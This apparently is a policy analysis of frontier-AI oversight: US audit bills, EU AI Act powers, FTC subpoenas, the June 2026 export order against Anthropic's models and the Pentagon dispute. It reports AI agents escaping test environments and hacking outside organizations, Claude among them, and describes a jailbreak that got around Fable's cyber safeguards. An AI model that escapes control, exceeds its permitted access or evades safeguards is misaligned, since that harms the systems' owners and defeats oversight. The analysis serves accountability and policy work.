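A developer can refuse the testing arrangements described above or attach conditions to them. An audit right removes that choice by giving an outsider a legal claim to access the company's records, staff or systems. Its value depends on who may look, at what and how often, who pays, who sees the result, and what follows if the result is bad. A weakness in one of these can undermine the others. For example, an auditor with full access who reports only to the company's managers can't warn anyone else.

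The United States has no federal audit right specific to frontier AI developers. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that the bills that would create one have yet to become law. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The European Commission can already compel developers to provide records, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its general consumer protection powers to demand the same kind of records.

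### Two checks in the FRONTIER Act

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill would create two checks, and the largest companies would face both. The table is based on the bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives.

| | Yearly compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
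| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance and safeguards good enough? |
| Who may look | A competent third party that the developer hires | A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) that the developer hires |
| At what | Records, staff and systems the auditor reasonably needs | The same, with internal use expressly included |
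| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who pays | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written |
| Who sees the full report | The developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The same, and the Attorney General on request |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted copy | A summary and a redacted copy |

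King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the compliance audit to a professor glancing at an essay to see that the student has answered the question. The IVO, by contrast, has to judge whether the argument is sound. A developer that promised very little could easily pass the compliance audit. The bill limits this by directing the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. But most of the topics a framework must cover concern how a developer does something, such as setting its risk thresholds, and the bill doesn't specify how well the developer must do it.

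IVOs would apply a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets this standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

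This standard may be easier to meet than it sounds. For example, a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If it also brings society $20 billion a year in benefits, it meets the standard, even if a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk. The IVO must list in its report the corrective actions "necessary to achieve" the acceptable level, and here none would be necessary. A standard of reasonable precautions would require the safeguard. The Under Secretary could bring the bill's standard closer to that one through the minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill also leaves to regulation.

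### One assessment, day by day

Suppose an IVO finishes a report on March 1 and concludes that the developer doesn't monitor its internal AI agents closely enough. The IVO must send the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't withhold a bad result. The developer then has 14 days, until March 15, to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO has seven more days, until March 22, to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. By March 31, 30 days after it received the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary the main findings, the IVO's opinion and a copy of its framework. It must publish the summary and the redacted report by the same date.

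If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, without waiting for this exchange. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model.

Developers keep changing their models, so a six-month report can go out of date in a week. The bill therefore requires an IVO to file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check whether someone else can reproduce the IVO's findings.

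The introduced bill's weakest point is that no provision plainly requires a developer to improve its plan if the IVO judges it inadequate on March 31. The text mentions "corrective action obligations" and lets the Under Secretary write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but both appear in the provisions on IVOs, so a developer could argue that they don't apply to it. The power to intervene is clear only once a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model for years, welcomed the bill but asked for tools that officials could use earlier.

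On November 19 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, outlined a revised version of the bill that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards and would widen independent verification, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). It would also let states keep stricter laws. Trahan had not released the full text as of November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, must start again.

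Even if the bill passed quickly, the first assessment report might not come until two and a half years after enactment, or at least five ordinary assessment periods. The Under Secretary would have about six months to write the licensing rules, and the first IVO might get its license six months after that. The largest developers would then have another year to hire an IVO, and the first report might follow six months later.

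### Penalties, redactions and immunity

A very large developer that refuses access, misses a deadline or misleads the Under Secretary in its follow-up report could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation lasts. The US Attorney General, or any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could sue to collect. Failing to give federal officials the IVO's supporting materials on request would carry no such penalty, although the US Attorney General could still ask a court to order the handover.

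The developer may remove trade secrets, security details and several other kinds of information from the public version of an assessment report if it describes and justifies each removal. One permitted ground is protecting its "risk-prevention mechanisms". Those mechanisms are what the IVO assesses, so a developer that used this ground freely could publish a report with little in it. Officials who think a redaction is too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. Members of the public can't ask for that review, and the bill exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

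If a catastrophic risk of a model materializes, the bill also bars lawsuits against any IVO that assessed the model and had a license at the time. The exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The person suing must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that followed its legal duties and the official guidance can't be found to have committed willful misconduct.

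The exception doesn't cover property. If a model shut down a port and caused $3 billion in losses without hurting anyone, the port's owner could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had knowingly ignored the danger. The IVO could lose its license, but that would not compensate anyone. This section of the bill doesn't give the developer the same protection, so the owner could still try to recover the money from the developer.

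Some protection is justified, because an organization with a few dozen staff can't insure itself against billions in damages, and few competent ones would apply for a license without a limit on liability. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a narrower safe harbor, which would protect auditors who work in good faith and follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability. The bill's protection depends mainly on holding a license. An exception for knowing falsehoods that covered property damage as well as injuries would keep most of the benefit and remove the worst cases.

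### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act lets a public authority inspect general-purpose AI models directly. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models and enforces the Act's rules on them. Its powers over them have applied since August 2, 2026, and work in stages.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. If this information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or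 other technical means.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission demands any of these measures, the AI Office can open a dialogue in which the provider offers commitments, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

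A provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. A single continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act would have to last 1,500 days, or more than four years, to cost as much.

These powers avoid the main conflict of interest in the American bill, because the provider neither chooses nor pays the examiner. They also let officials demand a correction before a catastrophe is imminent. Their weakness is that no company faces an evaluation every six months, so the AI Office must first notice a reason to act. It must also find enough skilled people to handle several cases at once.

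### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns AI agents that left their test environments in the summer of 2026, including the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's testing partner Irregular misconfigured an exercise, giving Claude a real internet connection instead of a simulated one. Claude then got into the systems of three organizations through simple weaknesses such as poor passwords, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

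Officials said on July 31, two days before the enforcement powers began, that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On October 9 Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of the scientific panel. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, on the panel's advice, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and had the replies by November 24. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which of them affected European companies and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since.

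Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though the decision may slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defense may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during the test phase but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico reports that this happened with Hugging Face.

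That answer makes practical sense, since a break-in harms the company whose server is breached whether or not the model was for sale. It is weaker as a reading of the text, because the exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, and an escape doesn't put a model on sale. The same provision excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, which may help the Commission, although these tests reached the real world only by accident.

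The company's duties provide a firmer argument. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing those models as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The research exemption should be little help for any model that was already on the market when it escaped. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to show that the duty applied before release, and a court may have to settle that. The timing could cause another dispute, because the incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on August 2, although the duties had by then applied for a year.

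### Investigation under consumer protection law

The US government can get a developer's internal records under existing law. The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, regardless of how much compute a company uses. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas about safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, according to its article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

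Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators want to know whether the companies took reasonable precautions against models that act without authorization, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies (Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*).

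The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case, which would be easier to bring than an unfairness case. If a company told customers that its models were under close control while its internal reports described escapes, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. Unfairness is harder to show because most of the organizations that the agents attacked were not the developer's customers. The closest precedent is the FTC's past action against companies that failed to protect consumers' data, but in those cases the consumers were the ones harmed. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has gone further and suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

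An FTC investigation has advantages over an audit because it is available now, it reaches developers of any size, and the company doesn't choose the investigator. But it looks back at incidents that are already known, and its purpose is to protect consumers, so it is a poor fit for a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. The FTC's staff are also mostly specialists in consumer and competition law. Ferguson has a possible conflict of interest, since he sits on a White House AI task force that seems to focus more on the industry's leadership than on regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

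States can use similar laws. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the FTC's action became public. A lawsuit lets the states seek documents through the court, as the newspapers did in their copyright case.

### When the developer picks the auditor

The FRONTIER Act's audits would happen regularly, which isn't guaranteed with investigations, but the developer would choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah lawmakers considering mandatory audits are trying to work out how to prevent this. The problem is worse for IVOs because the top tier has only about five companies. If five IVOs divided these companies equally, each would get all its assessment income from one client.

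The bill would require an applicant to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to report where its money comes from. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence, and Congress's audit office would report every year on the IVOs' independence. But a developer could still replace a strict IVO with a more lenient one when the contract ended.

Under the bill, an IVO must lose its license if a model it approved turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had pointed out the failure and the developer ignored its advice. This threat is a better way to keep standards up than competition between IVOs. King expects competition to work because each IVO would build a track record and no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive, but developers don't look for strictness when they choose an IVO.

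Someone has to discover the failure first. If each of the five companies had a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year, the industry would have one about every 20 years, which is too rare to distinguish good IVOs from bad ones. Smaller incidents would help to distinguish them, as would the Under Secretary's power to order a second assessment. If officials had a different IVO reassess a random sample of reports, careless approvals would be much riskier for the IVOs that gave them.

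Brundage and colleagues also propose requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For instance, developers could pay into a common fund that the government would use to hire and assign the IVOs.

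Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The FRONTIER Act gives that job to the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. An official can act with more legal force than a nonprofit, but the White House's treatment of CAISI, the government's own testing center, suggests how much such an office might change with political priorities. An earlier draft of the bill would have put CAISI's director in charge of licensing, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

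### Finding people who can do the work

The bill requires the largest developers to hire an IVO only after the Under Secretary has licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If no qualified organization applied, these developers would never have to undergo an IVO assessment, although they would still need a yearly compliance audit.

King thinks the market would attract former engineers from the big AI companies, insurance specialists and staff from government safety institutes. The engineers would know where to look for problems, but many probably still own shares in their old employers. A waiting period would make them more independent but leave fewer available when the first IVOs needed staff. The bill eases the shortage by letting IVOs subcontract specialized parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. The office that supervises IVOs would need experts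 too. At the panel that Keith covered, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned whether existing federal agencies have enough of them. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, which the earlier draft would have given $100 million a year.

Employees could point auditors to problems that outsiders would not think to look for. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new rules. Anyone could confidentially report a serious safety incident to the Under Secretary, but an engineer who knew that managers were hiding test results from the IVO would not necessarily have an incident to report. DLA Piper notes that the earlier draft would also have barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers.

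### Checking documents or checking models

An IVO could meet many of its duties by reading policies and interviewing managers. The bill gives it access to the developer's systems but doesn't expressly require it to test a model. However, an IVO's license application must describe the benchmarks and methods it will use, so the Under Secretary could insist on tests. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at the same panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Common standards would make reports easier to compare, but a standard that took several years to write could cover models no longer in use.

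Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company from one part of it, such as its model, because risk also comes from its hardware, its security and the way it makes decisions. In Anthropic's three incidents, a test of Claude alone could have shown that it was able to hack a weakly protected server, but not that a contractor had left the exercise connected to the internet. An auditor who only read the contractor's procedures would probably have missed that too, because finding it required trying the connection.

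Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much a given audit proves. Level 1 reflects the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

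The FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments would be close to level 2 if developers gave the access that the bill describes. They would cover less than the audits Brundage and colleagues propose, which would also examine harms short of a catastrophe, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Under that proposal, auditors would state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings would lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer held, whereas under the bill an IVO has to decide that its earlier finding is out of date.

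Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and stand to gain from a larger market for audits. The lead author's organization, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Its policy director, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that oversight is getting harder as models grow more powerful. But the paper acknowledges what audits can't yet do. At level 2, a developer determined to deceive its auditor might still succeed, for example by leaving a secret training run out of its records. Hashes the developer deposited during training, or traffic records from its data centers, would make that kind of lie harder to sustain.

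## Stopping a model under existing law: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

An auditor's finding that a model is dangerous doesn't shut the model down. No US statute was written to let an official stop a frontier model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped two of Anthropic's models in one evening. It used export controls, which it had previously applied in AI almost entirely to chips.

### From release to restoration

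Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and passed blocked requests to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported finding a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of the report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties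 but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

Americans in the United States lost access too, although the order did not restrict them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The license requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

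On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order's requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30, he lifted the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

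### The dispute over the jailbreak

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic had refused. InfoQ (2026) quotes his hope that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would go "back into general release".

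Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the government's evidence as verbal and the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

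By June 30 Anthropic had reviewed the Amazon report and acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also reported that the Commerce Department's own researchers at CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is an interested party, but its findings are specific, and the government has published nothing comparable in reply.

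Whether the findings should have settled the matter depends on what officials are trying to prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what attackers can already do. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous capability is enough to justify restricting a model, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defense works only under the incremental-risk approach. Hoefer takes the capability-based approach seriously because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. That argument is strongest for models with published weights, but Anthropic kept Fable on servers it controlled and could withdraw it within hours.

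To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. The classifier applies to all users. Under the export order, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality. Hoefer mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That concern would fit an export control much better, but that report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

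### How an "is informed" letter works

Most export license requirements come from published rules. BIS can also impose one on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which identifies the kind of transaction that now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a rule, and the letter is confidential.

The department has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often as a first step toward a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign person in the world and a product that had needed no license the day before.

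Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses and users linked to a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not name such a use and was not limited to those countries. The government's best answer is probably that access could be diverted to forbidden users, a risk Lutnick's later letters mention. That risk could justify checks on foreign customers who might be fronts for a military, but it is a weak reason to cut off a customer such as a hospital in Norway.

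The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This helps explain how Lutnick could act so quickly, but an interim control can still restrict only exports or transfers.

An export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the country. A deemed export happens inside the United States, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, meaning anyone who is not a citizen or lawful permanent resident. The law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. To count as a release, the act must reveal the technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not a release.

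Suppose a Canadian engineer with a work visa uses Fable in San Francisco, and an American uses it on a trip to Paris. If using the model counts as receiving its technology, the engineer's session is a deemed export to Canada. The American's session could be an ordinary export, because the technology has left the country. If users receive only answers, neither session exports the model.

### Does a user receive controlled technology?

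Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's authority at least plausible. He distinguishes between three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

Model weights fit export law best, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would therefore restrict some of Anthropic's foreign employees but hardly any customers.

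A dangerous answer could also qualify. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions that were necessary to build controlled hacking software, those instructions might be controlled technology, and the user would undoubtedly have received them. The same reasoning doesn't cover a recipe or a translation. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest. Its legal case would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

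Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the regulations, and Rozenshtein himself says it is "far from clear" that remote use is an export. Export controls have traditionally not covered foreigners' use of American online software, which is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026.

Harvard Law Review's essay argues this last point further. A Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The essay also rejects the argument based on the model's answers, because Lutnick's letter named the two models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. It adds that answers Fable has not yet generated are, at most, potential access.

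The government could reply that customers can copy a model by distillation, training a new model on its answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters this argument by comparing a model's answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make an answer a release.

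The comparison is convincing for foreign users inside the United States. It is less helpful for users abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code to another country can still be an export. Distillation may also be the more practical threat, since developers use it routinely. But it takes very many queries, so a control aimed at it would target customers who send suspicious volumes of them and would not need to block ordinary users.

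Harvard Law Review has the better argument about ordinary use based on the text of the regulations, and Rozenshtein's analysis mostly supports narrower controls than the one Lutnick imposed. BIS's later conduct also supports this view, since it relied on its power over the hardware when it restricted remote use of chips in November.

Other legal routes also had problems. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on unpublished weights did not mention a model's answers, and BIS was not enforcing it. The Treasury Department can restrict some cloud services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as it has for Russia, but the act forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

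Anthropic had another possible defense, an exception for software that its maker has already disseminated widely. The defense is awkward because Anthropic had never published the weights. But if the government argued that every user receives the technology, Anthropic could answer that it had already given that technology to the general public. That answer would not work for Mythos 5, which went to too few organizations.

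### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to cancel the order and signaled it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and had built its platform around the model. It also said the order went beyond what export and emergency powers law allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

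Legion dropped the case after access returned. Its lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the question had been whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court has answered it. A future challenge would be difficult partly because the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions under it from most of the ordinary law for reviewing agency decisions. A company would mainly have to show that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, and the government could again lift an order before a judge decided.

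### A fast order without published criteria

The order took effect three days after the models' release, far faster than any rulemaking or statutory audit. That speed would be valuable if a model were helping someone attack a power grid, but the order also took a tool away from people who defend such systems. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected for this reason. A license requirement limited to hacking tasks would have done less damage, if Anthropic could reliably separate those tasks from others.

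The secrecy is harder to defend. The public learned the wording of the letter because Bloomberg obtained a copy. When the restrictions ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department. Anthropic described its new classifier that day, but other developers could not tell how serious a jailbreak would have to be for them to receive a similar letter. Hoefer notes that CAISI already has the means to test models. But there is no published standard that connects its findings to particular restrictions.

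Besides the repaired filter, the government gained several commitments. Baran reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with officials on how it releases current and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments. They are voluntary in form, but Anthropic has already experienced the requirement that refusing could bring back.

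Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government treated Anthropic unfairly. Rozenshtein writes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Later in June, however, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Unlike that request, the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties. The difference may reflect Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix the flaw or hostility to the company.

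Few of the critics opposed all government power to stop a model. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but under clear rules and "without favor". Anthropic called for a statutory process, and bills introduced since would create one.

### Control through the Pentagon's purchases

Suspicion of favoritism came mostly from Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It then demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to give up those two limits. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with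 the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company's speech and denied it due process. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, whose main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, the Pentagon had backed away from. The day after the designation, the memo's author told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to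 forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld this designation by 2 to 1. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is a form of manipulation, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority, unlike Lin, found no violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, because the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

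The majority's reading could affect many other suppliers, since developers train nearly all commercial models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. The military needs to know whether its software will work in a crisis, but Lin's order describes how the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before use. The Pentagon can also buy another product without calling the first supplier a danger.

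| | Export order of June 12 | Section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Foreign access to two models | Anthropic's role in supplying national security systems | Use of Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and contract work |
| Main legal question | Is using a model an export? | Does the risk have to come from an adversary? | Does manipulation require bad intent? |
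| Result | Lifted after 18 days; no ruling | Anthropic won on August 27 | Government won on September 25 |

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the FASCSA case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive. Those cases show that a rehearing is possible, but not how often the court refuses one. Meanwhile, a defense contractor must keep Claude out of its Pentagon work but may use it for other customers.

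## Proposed registration, licenses and emergency orders for frontier models

Since the June order to Anthropic, members of Congress and the company have proposed laws for dealing with dangerous models. The proposals draw on three designs, which differ mainly in what happens if officials do nothing.

A developer that only has to register can proceed without approval, but one that needs a license must wait for approval before a training run or release. If officials can only issue stop orders, work continues until they intervene. An understaffed office delays safe models under licensing and fails to stop dangerous ones under stop orders.

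### How the debate moved away from licensing

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the best-known early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued for acting before release because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and a model's capabilities tend to spread. They called for safety standards, registration and some means of enforcement, such as a supervisor with enforcement powers or a license to develop or deploy frontier models. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate panel that a new agency should license the most capable models.

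By 2026 the federal government had moved away from licensing frontier models. The June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, and the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September relies mostly on voluntary measures. Even the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would license the private assessors (IVOs) that examine the largest developers, but not the models.

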